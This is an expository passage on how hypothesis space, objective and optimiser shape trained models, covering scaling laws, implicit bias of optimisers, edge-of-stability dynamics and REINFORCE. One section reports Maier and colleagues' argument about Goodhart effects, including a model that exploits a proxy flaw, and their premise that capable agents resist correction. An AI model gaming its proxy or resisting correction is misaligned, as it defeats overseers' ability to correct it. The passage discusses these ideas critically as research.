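The largest model has the smallest approximation error but the worst predicted loss. The curve is almost flat between the first two rows, so the formula doesn't determine the best size very precisely. Minimising the predicted loss for a fixed budget C gives a best N that grows as C to the power β/(α + β), about 0.45 with these rounded figures.

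Recent studies have refitted the Chinchilla law after changing one part of the system. *Stabilizing Native Low-Rank LLM Pretraining* (2026) changes the hypothesis space by building weight matrices as products of thinner ones. Its exponents are close to Chinchilla's 0.46 for parameters and 0.54 for tokens, but slightly favour smaller models and more text. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) changes the objective from continuing a text to restoring a corrupted one. Both exponents are about 0.50, but the best configuration uses 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as it would under the Chinchilla law.

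In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with five optimisers, in over 250 runs, and first fitted a separate scaling law to each optimiser. On the same dataset, the fitted floor E was 2.11 for AdamW and 1.90 for Muon, a newer method. The entropy of a text can't depend on the optimiser, so at least one of those floors is not the entropy. The other constants were unstable too (A was 4,966 ± 4,612 for AdamW), because very different combinations of constants fit the same runs almost equally well.

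Their remedy was to keep AdamW's five constants for every optimiser and fit only two multipliers, one on N and one on D. For models in the style of OLMo, an open language model, the multiplier on N stayed near 1 and the multiplier on D varied:

| Optimiser | Floor E, separate fits | Multiplier on data, OLMo-style | Multiplier on data, Llama-style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdamW | 2.11 | 1 | 1 |
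| Muon | 1.90 | 2.08 | 1.41 |
| Scion | 1.80 | 1.99 | 1.73 |
| Shampoo | 2.00 | 1.55 | 1.16 |
| SOAP | 2.00 | 2.57 | 1.75 |

On the OLMo-style models, switching from AdamW to Muon lowered the loss about as much as doubling the training text. The shared version also more than halved the error in predicting the losses of the 1.5-billion-parameter models from smaller ones. But the multipliers differ a lot between the two model families, and they are based on token counts. SOAP's steps are slower, and its advantage on the OLMo-style models fell from 2.57 to 1.44 when Volkova and colleagues measured running time instead.

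This makes it hard to call the data term an estimation error, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) and *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) do. The latter traces the formula to Bottou and Bousquet. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) calls the same term an optimisation error. Volkova and colleagues derive a law of the same shape for gradient descent on a quadratic loss with no sampling error, so we can't tell from the curve's shape which label is right. In a single pass over the data, training on more tokens also means taking more steps, and the data term includes the effects of both.

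Even the additive form is an assumption. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) gives an alternative formula that raises a sum of the two terms to a power, so no part of the loss can be attributed to N or D alone. *Predictable Scale* (2025) lets the exponent on D vary with N. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* also defines L(N, D) as the best loss over a sweep of step sizes, batch sizes and similar settings, so a run with poorly chosen settings should have a loss above the curve. A scaling law is a useful summary of well-tuned runs within the range it was fitted to, and the split behind it explains why it has roughly this shape.

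Pachocki proposes perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards, and has published figures for OpenAI's models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a trend to those figures. The loss on a fixed held-out set of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. The acceleration can't be attributed to larger models, more data or better optimisers from a trend by date alone, because all of them can change from one model to the next.

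The pretraining loss also doesn't measure what later stages of training add. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared openly released reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their scores on an index combining many benchmarks still rose about half as fast as those of the best open models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for closed models, which Ivanov calls far from given, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

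### One equation for many objectives

Log loss on text is one objective among many. Hu and Xing (2023), in *Toward a 'Standard Model' of Machine Learning*, write a large family of them as special cases of one "standard equation". Besides the model p_θ, it has a second distribution q, which acts as a teacher. In its simpler form, training minimises over both q and θ:

−α H(q) + β D(q, p_θ) − E_q[f]

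H(q) is the uncertainty of the teacher q, usually its entropy, and the first term favours a teacher that spreads its probability over many outcomes. The divergence D measures how far the model is from the teacher. The experience function f scores each possible outcome t by how well it agrees with the available data, rules or rewards, and the last term favours a teacher that puts its probability on high-scoring outcomes. The weights α and β set the balance between the three terms.

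Maximum likelihood, the principle behind the log loss, follows in two steps. Take D to be the cross-entropy, −E_q[ln p_θ], and hold θ fixed. Setting the derivative with respect to q(t) to zero, with the constraint that q sums to 1, gives

q(t) ∝ exp((β ln p_θ(t) + f(t)) / α)

Let f(t) be the logarithm of the share of training examples equal to t, set α = 1 and make β tiny. The model's term almost vanishes, the exponential cancels the logarithm, and q becomes the distribution of the training data. With q fixed, only the divergence depends on θ, so the second step maximises the average of ln p_θ over the training data, which is the same as minimising the log loss.

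A coin that came up heads three times in four throws gives f = ln 0.75 for heads and ln 0.25 for tails. The teacher gives heads a probability of about 0.75, and the model copies it. With β = 0.01, repeating the two steps settles at 0.752. With β = 1 and a start at 0.5, the model's probability of heads rises to 0.75, 0.9, 0.96 and on towards 1, because each new teacher multiplies the data's frequencies by the model's previous probabilities.

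For self-supervised learning, Hu and Xing keep the same settings and add a rule that splits each text into an input and a target. Other settings give example reweighting, active learning (where the learner requests labels) and reinforcement learning methods based on expected return. The equation is useful for seeing how objectives relate to each other. It can cover so many methods because f, D, α and β are free and because it doesn't specify the model p_θ, which Hu and Xing say can be a neural network, a prompt or a knowledge graph.

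The equation also specifies very little about the procedure. Alternating between q and θ is an optimisation scheme, but its second step is just "find the best θ". That step takes one line of algebra for the coin, but for a language model it is the entire pretraining run. The equation doesn't specify the starting weights, batch size, step size or stopping rule, so two teams could agree on every term in it and train models that behave differently.

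### Do trained systems satisfy their objective?

Maier and colleagues build on Hu and Xing's framework to question the common description of a system trained to minimise a loss as one that minimises it. They call this the objective satisfaction assumption, and define it strictly as the claim that the trained model has the lowest population objective of all possible functions, including those outside H. They argue that it almost never holds, because real models are finite, data are limited and optimisers stop early, so the approximation, estimation and optimisation errors are all nonzero. Even if these errors were zero, the stated objective would still differ from G.

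The conclusion that the assumption almost never holds is right, but one step in the proof is wrong. The proof relies on all three errors being nonnegative, so that any single nonzero error would break the assumption. But the optimisation error can be negative. In the example with y = ±1, a procedure that takes no steps returns c = 0, the best possible prediction. Its estimation error of 1 and optimisation error of −1 cancel, so the assumption holds exactly. Such cancellation would be very unlikely in a large network, so the conclusion still stands.

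A bigger weakness is that the assumption is so strict that we learn little when it fails. A model of a fair coin violates it whether it gives heads a probability of 0.5001 or 0.9. In practice, it matters how large the shortfall is and which inputs it affects. A better argument for their worry is that an average can hide rare but severe failures. An average excess loss of 0.001 per token could come from a tiny error on every token, or from an excess of 10 on one token in 10,000.

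The rest of their argument concerns Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Training maximises a proxy M. Whether the models with the highest M also do well on the goal G depends on how often the gap M − G takes extreme values compared with G itself. Selecting harder on M keeps helping if extreme gaps are rarer than extreme values of G, but it can become useless or harmful if they are more common. Maier and colleagues cite proofs of this for particular families of distributions.

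A hypothetical population of 1,000 models shows how the harm can appear late. Suppose 999 of them have proxy scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each model's true value equals its proxy score. The remaining model exploits a flaw in the proxy, so it scores 10 but has a true value of −5.

| Models kept, by proxy score | Average true value |
| --- | --- |
| All 1,000 | 0.49 |
| Top 500 | 0.74 |
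| Top 100 | 0.89 |
| Top 10 | 0.40 |
| Top 1 | −5 |

Without the exploiting model, selection would help however small the selected fraction. Maier and colleagues argue that general-purpose systems probably resemble the harmful case, which they call a "plausible default", because a proxy for complex human preferences leaves many things unconstrained. This is a judgement about an unknown distribution and doesn't follow from the theorems. The theorems also cover only selecting the top fraction of a fixed population of models. A longer training run or a larger network changes the population, so it isn't obvious how much selection a given increase in compute amounts to.

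They then add the premise that capable agents tend to resist correction, whatever their goals, and conclude that optimisation of general-purpose AI needs a principled limit because nobody can locate the turning point in advance. Uncertainty about the turning point is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the point is near. They suggest stopping training early or restricting the size of the model. Both methods deliberately accept more optimisation or approximation error, and deciding how much to accept requires the knowledge of G that the designers lack.

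## The optimisation procedure: which solution it picks

When the objective has a single minimum and training reaches it, the optimiser is only a solver. The hypothesis space, the data and the objective already determine the answer, and a better optimiser just finds it sooner. The loss in the line-fitting example has one minimum, so any procedure that reaches it returns the same line.

Large networks rarely meet either condition. The random-label experiment showed that a network can have enough capacity to fit any labels, so many of its hypotheses have zero training loss but give different outputs on new inputs. Language model pretraining stops well short of any minimum, so its result depends on the path training takes as well as the objective. When several hypotheses have the same score, which one is chosen depends on the procedure. A procedure's tendency to pick some equally good hypotheses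 over others is called its implicit bias.

### One equation with two unknowns

Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has one training example, with input (1, 2) and target 5. The loss is half the squared error, ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)². It is zero whenever w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, so the solutions form a line.

Write e for the error, w₁ + 2w₂ − 5. The slope of the loss is e in w₁ and 2e in w₂, so the slope in w₂ is always twice as large. Starting from (0, 0), three procedures use these slopes differently:

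- Gradient descent changes w₂ twice as much as w₁. It moves through points of the form (t, 2t), and 5t = 5 gives (1, 2).
- Sign descent ignores the size of the slopes and changes both parameters by the same amount. It moves through (t, t), and 3t = 5 gives (5/3, 5/3).
- Descent on the steepest coordinate changes only the parameter with the larger slope, which is always w₂. It ends at (0, 2.5).

All three converge only if their steps are small enough or shrink fast enough. The middle columns of the table give three measures of a solution's size: the sum of the absolute weights (L1 norm), the ordinary length (L2 norm) and the largest absolute weight (L∞ norm).

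| Procedure | Solution | L1 | L2 | L∞ | Prediction for (1, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | 3 | 2.24 | 2 | 1 |
| Sign descent | (1.67, 1.67) | 3.33 | 2.36 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Steepest coordinate | (0, 2.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

Of all the solutions, including those not in the table, gradient descent finds the one with the smallest L2 norm, sign descent the smallest L∞ norm and steepest coordinate descent the smallest L1 norm. Each procedure moves in the direction that increases the prediction, w₁ + 2w₂, the most per unit of its own norm. A move with L∞ norm 1 raises the prediction by at most 3, so a solution needs an L∞ norm of at least 5/3 to reach the target of 5. For the L2 and L1 norms, the largest increases per unit are √5 and 2, so the minimum norms are √5 and 2.5.

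The data give no reason to prefer any of the three predictions for (1, 0). All three models predict 10 for (2, 4), because it is a multiple of the training input. A second training example with input (1, 0) and target 2 would leave (2, 1.5) as the only solution, so the choice of procedure would again affect only the speed.

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, asked how far such results extend. For gradient descent on a linear model with squared error, the results hold for any number of equations. Every gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the parameters can only move within the space that those inputs span. That space, shifted to the starting point, contains exactly one zero-loss solution, the one closest to the start in ordinary distance. As long as training converges, it reaches this solution whatever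 the step size and whether or not it uses random batches. The same is true with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, if the parameters start at zero.

For other norms, the matching descent method doesn't always reach the solution of smallest norm. Gunasekar and colleagues give an example with the equations w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1 and w₁ + 2w₂ = 10, and a norm between L1 and L2. The method reached different solutions with different step sizes, and it missed the smallest-norm solution even with infinitely small steps. Steepest-coordinate descent can also miss the solution of smallest L1 norm when there are several equations. So the match between procedures and norms in the table is exact for one equation but doesn't always hold for several.

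### The starting point and the choice of parameters

If gradient descent starts at (3, 0) instead of (0, 0), it ends at (3.4, 0.8) and predicts 3.4 for the input (1, 0). This prediction is the sum of the predictions for two parts of the input, (0.2, 0.4), which is parallel to the training input, and (0.8, −0.4), which is perpendicular to it. The training example fixes the prediction for the parallel part at 1. Training never changes the prediction for the perpendicular part, which stays at 3 × 0.8 = 2.4.

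In *Identity Crisis*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019) proved the same for a one-layer network trained to reproduce a single image. On images unlike the training image, the random initial weights determine most of the output, which looks like noise. They also found that deeper linear networks tend to output the training image whatever the input. Stacking linear layers adds essentially no new functions, provided no layer is too narrow, so the hypothesis space, objective and optimiser were the same and only the parameterisation differed.

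The one-equation example shows the same effect if w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂², both u's start at 0.01, and gradient descent runs on the u's with very small steps. Each weight then grows at a rate proportional to its current size. By the time w₁ has grown by a factor of k, w₂ has grown by a factor of k², because the objective's slope is twice as large along w₂. The equation holds at k ≈ 158, where the weights are about (0.016, 2.49). Gradient descent therefore ends almost where steepest-coordinate descent did, with one weight near zero.

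Pascanu and colleagues discuss power-propagation, which uses this effect to produce sparse networks, in which most weights are close to zero and can be deleted. The method replaces each weight with a power of a new parameter. They point out that one can instead keep the network unchanged and multiply each slope by a power of the weight's current size. For the squares above and very small steps, multiplying by the weight itself has the same effect. The same bias can therefore come from the parameterisation or from the optimiser. They argue for using the optimiser because nobody can redesign the architecture of a large model after pretraining, but anyone who fine-tunes it can choose the update rule. Convergence is slower, however, because small weights barely move.

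### Adam, and why AdamW's decay is not a penalty

Adam and its variant AdamW are the usual optimisers for large networks. Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's slope and squared slope, and divides the first average by the square root of the second. Without the averaging, this would be the slope divided by its absolute value, which is the slope's sign, so Adam would reduce to sign descent.

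Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, replaced Adam's square root with an adjustable exponent p. Setting p = 0 gives ordinary gradient descent with momentum, and p = ½ gives Adam. In the one-equation example without memory, p = ¼ gives (1.31, 1.85), which lies between the other two solutions. When they compared runs in controlled experiments at equal training loss instead of after equal numbers of steps, most of the effect of the learning rate (the step size) disappeared, but p still affected how updates were divided among the parameters. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, a larger p lowered the loss more on most images but could raise it on the hardest ones.

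AdamW adds weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to adding a penalty (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²) to the objective, because the penalty's slope for each weight w is λw, and subtracting it shrinks the weight. Adam would divide the penalty's slope along with the rest of the gradient, whereas AdamW applies the shrinkage separately. AdamW's weight decay is therefore not equivalent to the penalty, though people often describe it that way.

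Adding the penalty with λ = 0.1 to the one-equation loss gives a single minimum at about (0.98, 1.96). All three procedures, including sign descent, converge to it if their steps shrink suitably.

Sign descent can instead drop the penalty and shrink each weight directly, as AdamW does. The two slopes always have the same sign, so both weights receive the same push at every step. Each weight settles where the average push balances its decay, so the weights end up equal. The result is (1.67, 1.67) from any starting point, with zero loss instead of the small loss that the penalty would leave. Increasing λ to 1 limits each weight to 1, because the push can't exceed 1 and the decay is λ times the weight. The model then ends at (1, 1) and predicts 3 for its training example.

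AdamW averages over many steps, so it won't follow this calculation exactly. But it is still wrong to describe an AdamW run as minimising the loss plus a squared-weight penalty, because that optimisation problem has a different solution. For some problems, there are proofs that no regulariser accounts for the solutions that stochastic gradient descent reaches.

### Classification and the maximum margin

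Unlike the squared error of a linear model, the log loss used in classification may have no minimum at finite weights. Suppose a linear classifier outputs the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the data are linearly separable, meaning that some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly. Doubling those weights makes every prediction more confident and lowers the loss. Training therefore increases the weights indefinitely, but the classifications depend only on their direction.

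Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that under gradient descent the direction of the weight vector converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training points. This happens even though the objective has no margin term. The result holds for any starting point and any small enough step size.

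The reason is easiest to see with the exponential loss, exp(−margin score), where the margin score is the weighted sum multiplied by the correct label (+1 or −1). Each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to its loss. As the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary, which have the smallest scores, dominate the gradient because the exponential turns small differences in score into large ratios between losses. Eventually these examples alone determine the direction of the weights.

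Suppose training starts at zero, with a step size of 0.1 and two positive examples, (1, 2) and (2, 0). The first step goes in the direction (3, 2), the sum of the two inputs. The maximum-margin direction is (2, 1), which gives both inputs the same score. The later rows of this table come from the formula that Soudry and colleagues derive for late training.

| Steps | Loss | w₂/w₁ |
| --- | --- | --- |
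| 1 | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.56 |
| 1 million | 0.000003 | 0.53 |
| 1 billion | 0.000000003 | 0.52 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.5 |

The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the distance from the final direction falls only in proportion to 1/log t. Soudry and colleagues suggest this as a reason why training sometimes keeps improving a classifier after it has stopped making training errors and its loss is tiny. This slow convergence also means that a real run may stop far from the theorem's limit.

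Gunasekar and colleagues extended the theorem to the other descent methods, each of which approaches the largest margin measured in its own norm. If the only example is (1, 2) with a positive label, the three procedures keep moving in the directions (1, 2), (1, 1) and (0, 1), respectively. They then classify the new input (3, −2) as negative, positive and negative, respectively. The final direction of AdaGrad, a forerunner of Adam, can instead depend on the starting point and step size.

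These theorems concern linear classifiers that can be trained to zero loss. Language model pretraining is far from that case, since its loss stays well above zero.

### What a finite step size adds

In the one-equation example the step size doesn't affect the solution. In networks it can, even without any randomness. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, compared gradient descent with gradient flow, the smooth path it would follow with infinitely small steps. Gradient descent computes a slope, then moves in a straight line for a distance set by the step size h, while the smooth path would already have begun to curve. They asked which loss has a smooth path that matches the actual steps more closely, and found

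E(θ) + (h/4) ‖∇E(θ)‖²

where E is the original loss and ‖∇E‖² is the sum of its squared slopes. To derive it, let H be the matrix of second derivatives of E. Over a time h, gradient flow moves by −h∇E + (h²/2)H∇E, plus smaller terms, while a gradient step moves by −h∇E alone. Cancelling the difference requires an extra velocity of −(h/2)H∇E. This is exactly the downhill direction of (h/4)‖∇E‖², because the gradient of ‖∇E‖² is 2H∇E. The mismatch per step then shrinks from order h² to order h³.

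For the one equation, the squared slopes add up to 5e², which is ten times the loss, so the extra term only rescales the loss and the path stays the same. The term does change the path in the two-parameter network from the section on hypothesis spaces, v · max(0, wx). With one training point at x = 1, the modified loss is E × [1 + (h/2)(w² + v²)], which favours smaller values of w² + v². At a minimum, this sum equals the sharpness (the greatest curvature), so larger steps lead towards flatter minima.

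The modified loss has the same global minima as the original and affects only which of them training reaches. Barrett and Dherin note that it doesn't help training escape a poor local minimum. As a check, they added the gradient term to the loss explicitly and trained with small steps, and this also raised test accuracy on photographs.

Not every optimiser has this effect. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* extends the analysis to random batches, but *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) finds a different term for Adam. This term involves the sum of the absolute slopes and typically hinders the reduction of that sum.

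### The edge of stability

Barrett and Dherin's approximation requires moderate steps, and full-batch training of neural networks usually leaves that range. On a quadratic loss with curvature S, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − hS. If S is greater than 2/h, this factor is below −1, so each step moves the parameter across the minimum and further away from it. This suggests that training should fail wherever the sharpness exceeds 2/h.

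Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness throughout training. It rose to about 2/h and stayed there, while the loss went up and down over short periods but fell over long ones. When they cut the step size partway through a run, from 2/200 to 2/300, the sharpness immediately began to rise again. Training with steps small enough to avoid the limit is far too slow for practical use, but when they trained one image classifier this way, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6.

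The two-parameter network shows why training need not diverge when sharpness exceeds the limit. If the target at x = 1 is 3 and training starts at w = 5, v = 0.5, gradient flow ends at a minimum with sharpness 25.5. Gradient descent with step size 0.1 can't settle there, because its limit is 2/0.1 = 20.

| Step | Prediction at x = 1 | Loss | w² + v² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.5 | 0.125 | 25.3 |
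| 2 | 1.81 | 0.71 | 24.8 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 3.69 | 23.4 |
| 6 | −1.77 | 11.4 | 19.1 |
| 8 | 0.11 | 4.17 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 2.79 | 0.02 | 12.5 |
| End | 3 | 0 | 12.7 |

Each step multiplies the imbalance w² − v² by 1 − h²r², where r is the target minus the prediction. Overshooting makes r large, which reduces the imbalance, and therefore the sharpness, until gradient descent can converge. All minima with positive w give the same function here, but in a larger network different minima usually give different functions.

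In real networks the sharpness tends to rise again, so the oscillation continues. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes the average path instead of each jump. If the parameters swing by a distance x along the direction of greatest curvature, the gradient terms proportional to x cancel between the two sides of the swing, leaving a smaller term equal to ½x² times the gradient of the sharpness. On average, gradient descent therefore reduces both the loss and the sharpness.

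They found the strength of this extra term by requiring it to cancel the tendency of the sharpness to rise above 2/h, which only one average value of x² does. The resulting smooth path, the central flow, is the same as following the gradient of the loss while staying in the region where the sharpness is at most 2/h. The step size thus sets both the speed of training and which part of the parameter space training can use.

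The central flow stayed close to the actual parameters over long runs on several architectures and predicted the size of the oscillations. Barrett and Dherin's modified loss was slightly more accurate than gradient flow below the limit, but it failed at the edge of stability, where most of the discrepancy arises. This limits its use as an account of full-batch training at ordinary step sizes, though it doesn't refute the modified loss's derivation. The central flow's derivation is informal, and the flow is less accurate at large step sizes. It is also often less accurate with the log loss than with squared error, and it doesn't yet cover random batches. Real runs also change the step size on a schedule, which would move the limit during training.

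### Comparisons of trained networks

Pascanu and colleagues tested whether the choice of optimiser affects a network that learns several tasks in turn. They made three tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by scrambling the pixels differently for each. They trained a network with one hidden layer on these tasks using SGD, AdamW or Shampoo. Unlike AdamW, Shampoo takes into account how changing one weight alters the slope of the loss with respect to other weights.

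The three optimisers started from identical weights in each of 10 trials and used the same batch size. The team tuned the other settings separately for each optimiser and stopped training on each task at the lowest test error. After training on all three tasks, the Shampoo networks had the best average performance across them. Since early stopping had already given each optimiser its best result on each task, the team attributes the advantage to less forgetting. In a network with 100 hidden units, training with Shampoo also produced internal activations that varied along fewer directions.

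In a further test, networks were trained on the digits 0 and 1 for one pass through the data, then on 2 and 3, and so on. The network trained with Adam was accurate only on the last pair, and lowering its learning rate didn't help. The one trained with Shampoo kept some accuracy on earlier pairs.

These are very small networks on an easy dataset, and the paper compares its examples to thought experiments. Other work on forgetting doesn't rank optimisers consistently either. *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?* (2021) also found Adam particularly prone to forgetting, but SGD did best overall. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning forgets less when it uses the same optimiser as pretraining, so the best choice may depend on how the model was pretrained.

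The ranking of optimisers by ordinary test accuracy also varies between studies. Gunasekar and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which adaptive methods such as Adam generalised worse than SGD with momentum, even after both had reached a global minimum. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) found the reverse. When its networks first fitted their training data, validation accuracy was 67.9% with SGD, 77.9% with SGD and momentum, 84.8% with Adam and 85.3% with AdamW or Muon. Further training didn't close the gap. Together these results are good evidence that the choice of optimiser affects generalisation, but they give little support to the claim that any one optimiser has the better bias.

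A more direct test compares models with equal errors. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained four architectures with SGD, Adam and Muon to forecast the volatility of US shares, and tested them on 564,795 observations. Most combinations of architecture and optimiser had statistically indistinguishable average errors. To rule out luck, they then trained each architecture from three shared starting points, with the data in the same order for every optimiser.

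In 11 of the 12 comparisons between optimisers, the predictions differed 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as those from repeated runs with a single optimiser. The exception was the comparison of Adam and Muon on a transformer. Predictions differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of the models' errors differed by less than 0.7% of it. For one simple network, the errors under SGD and Adam differed by at most 0.00002, but the predictions differed by 0.0593. Portfolios built from the forecasts had similar risk-adjusted returns before costs, but the amount of trading they required differed by up to 58% depending on the optimiser.

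Share volatility is very noisy, and a simple linear model with hand-chosen averages had a lower error than any of the networks. Many different functions fit such data about equally well, so the optimiser has an unusually large influence on which one is learned. The team also tuned the learning rate and weight decay for each combination, so the comparison is between whole training configurations. Even so, equal test error clearly did not make the models interchangeable.

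### Does random search do just as well?

Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, challenged the importance of gradient descent. They found that networks could generalise even when random search, not gradient descent, found weights with zero training loss. If so, the architecture explains much of why networks generalise.

This would not work for the one-equation model. If we draw a solution at random with both weights between −10 and 10, w₁ is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, and so is the prediction for (1, 0). The linear model has one parameter setting per function, so a random draw does not favour any function, whereas neural networks have many settings for some functions and few for others.

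*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) turned this into a theorem for ReLU networks with continuous weights. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d can represent the true function to within a set tolerance. One can build it into a larger network of width W and depth D by giving the spare units biases so negative that they always output zero. The weights leading out of those units then have no effect and can take any value. The small network therefore corresponds to a large volume of settings in the larger one, even after allowing for small errors in the weights that do matter.

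The probability that a setting which predicts badly elsewhere fits all n training examples falls exponentially with n. Comparing the volume of such settings with the volume of settings that compute the true function gives a bound on the error rate of a random zero-loss network. The bound is about wdWD/n, up to constants and logarithms, where W and D are the network's width and depth, and w and d are the width and depth needed to compute the true function. For a network of width 100 and depth 5, and a true function that needs width 5 and depth 2, wdWD is 5,000, although the large network has over 40,000 weights.

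The theorem also allows for wrong labels, but the guarantee weakens quickly. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the bound is at least of order Wε, so at width 100 it guarantees nothing once 1% of the labels are wrong. Madhow and Wang acknowledge that their learning rule is unrealistic, since sampling large networks this way is infeasible.

The theorem shows that generalisation doesn't always need a special optimiser, but it doesn't show that the optimiser makes no difference. It bounds the average error of random solutions, so gradient descent could still do better than that average, and two optimisers with the same error rate could still make different predictions. In the digit experiment by Pakman and colleagues, gradient descent did better than a typical random network that fitted the same images. Cortesi and colleagues' models made different predictions even where their average errors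 didn't differ. Comparing only the test accuracy of random search and gradient descent would miss such differences.

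## Reinforcement learning: the objective over policies

In the examples so far, the training data stay fixed while the hypothesis changes. Moving the line doesn't move the four points, so the same data give the loss of any line. In reinforcement learning, the hypothesis chooses actions, and those actions affect which data are collected. The three parts are still present: the hypotheses are policies, the objective is the expected return, and the procedure is usually some form of gradient ascent. But data from one policy are of little use for evaluating a very different policy, and some popular algorithms optimise a different function from the one their designers wrote down.

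### States, actions and return

An agent interacts with an environment in steps. At each step, the environment is in some state s, and the agent takes an action a and receives a numerical reward r(s, a). The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). An episode is one run from a starting state to an end. In control tasks, as *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, the reward often combines several components, such as progress, control cost and smoothness.

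A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Its objective is the expected return:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The discount γ makes later rewards count less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 now and a reward of 10 three steps later give a return of 1 + 0.9³ × 10 = 8.29.

Language models fit this scheme in two ways. *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025) treats each token as an action and the prompt plus the tokens so far as the state, with the only reward coming after the last token. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (Gong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) treats the whole response as a single action. Without a discount, both approaches give the same return, so the examples below use whole responses.

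The difference from supervised learning shows in where the parameters θ appear:

supervised risk = Σ P(x, y) · loss(h_θ(x), y)

expected reward = Σ π_θ(y) · R(y)

θ changes the losses in the first sum and the probabilities in the second, while the other factor in each sum stays fixed. Suppose the present policy gives answer A with probability 0.01, and we use its samples to score a policy that gives A with probability 0.5. Each A in the sample then needs a weight of 50. A sample of 100 contains one A on average and none at all 37% of the time, so the estimate is correct on average but nearly useless. For a policy that gives A with probability 0.012, the weights are all close to 1 and the same samples work well. In practice, we can therefore estimate the objective from these samples only for policies near the present one, and training has to keep collecting new samples as the policy changes.

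### The REINFORCE estimator

Nobody can compute the sum over all possible responses, and the reward may come from a program with no useful slope. A rule from calculus avoids both problems. Since the gradient of ln π is ∇π/π, we can replace ∇π by π∇ln π:

∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π_θ(y) = Σ π_θ(y) R(y) ∇ln π_θ(y) = E[R(y) ∇ln π_θ(y)]

The last expression is an average over the policy's own responses, so sampling a response and multiplying the gradient of its log probability by its reward gives an estimate of ∇J that is correct on average. This is Williams's REINFORCE algorithm from 1992. It also works for longer episodes, because the log probability of an episode is a sum of policy terms and environment terms, and the environment terms drop out of the gradient since they don't depend on θ. The reward enters only as a multiplier on the update, and the formula doesn't require the model to represent or seek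 it.

Suppose a model has one parameter, the log-odds of answering a question correctly, and currently answers correctly with probability p = 0.2. The slope of ln π, the log-probability of the sampled answer, is 0.8 for the right answer and −0.2 for the wrong one. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the REINFORCE estimate is 0.8 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise. Its average is 0.16, which equals p(1 − p), the true slope of the expected reward.

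These estimates are noisy. A common remedy is to subtract a baseline from the reward, usually an estimate of the expected reward. The average of ∇ln π over the policy's own responses is zero, so subtracting a constant doesn't change the expected gradient. With a baseline of 0.2, the estimate is 0.64 for a right answer and 0.04 for a wrong one. The average is still 0.16, but the variance falls from 0.102 to 0.058.

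For language models, the usual baseline is the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. Gong and colleagues analyse how many responses to sample. With a fixed budget, more responses per prompt give a better baseline but leave room for fewer prompts. In their formula, the best number of responses per prompt, or group size, is 1 + √(c₃/c₁), where c₁ measures how much the gradient differs between prompts and c₃ measures part of the noise within a prompt. If c₃ is 225 times c₁, the best group size is 16. The ratio changes during training, and models trained with their adaptive group sizes did better than models trained with fixed ones.

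### Sample weights and the functions they climb

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, asked what such algorithms climb when every answer is simply right or wrong. They consider a general algorithm that picks a question x, samples M answers, gives each answer a weight Zᵢ and makes the update

θ ← θ + η (1/M) Σ Zᵢ ∇ln π_θ(yᵢ | x)

This is a weighted supervised update on the model's own answers. Let p be the probability that the model answers x correctly. Suppose the weight of an answer depends only on whether it is right and on how many of the other M − 1 answers are right. If s of the others are right, let b_s be the weight of a right answer and a_s the weight of a wrong one.

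First hold s fixed. Adding the same constant to both weights has no effect on average, for the same reason that a baseline has none, so only the gap b_s − a_s matters. The expected contribution of the answer is (b_s − a_s)∇p. Averaging over s, which follows a binomial distribution, gives

expected update ∝ w(p) ∇p, with w(p) = Σ (b_s − a_s) · Prob(s of the other M − 1 are right)

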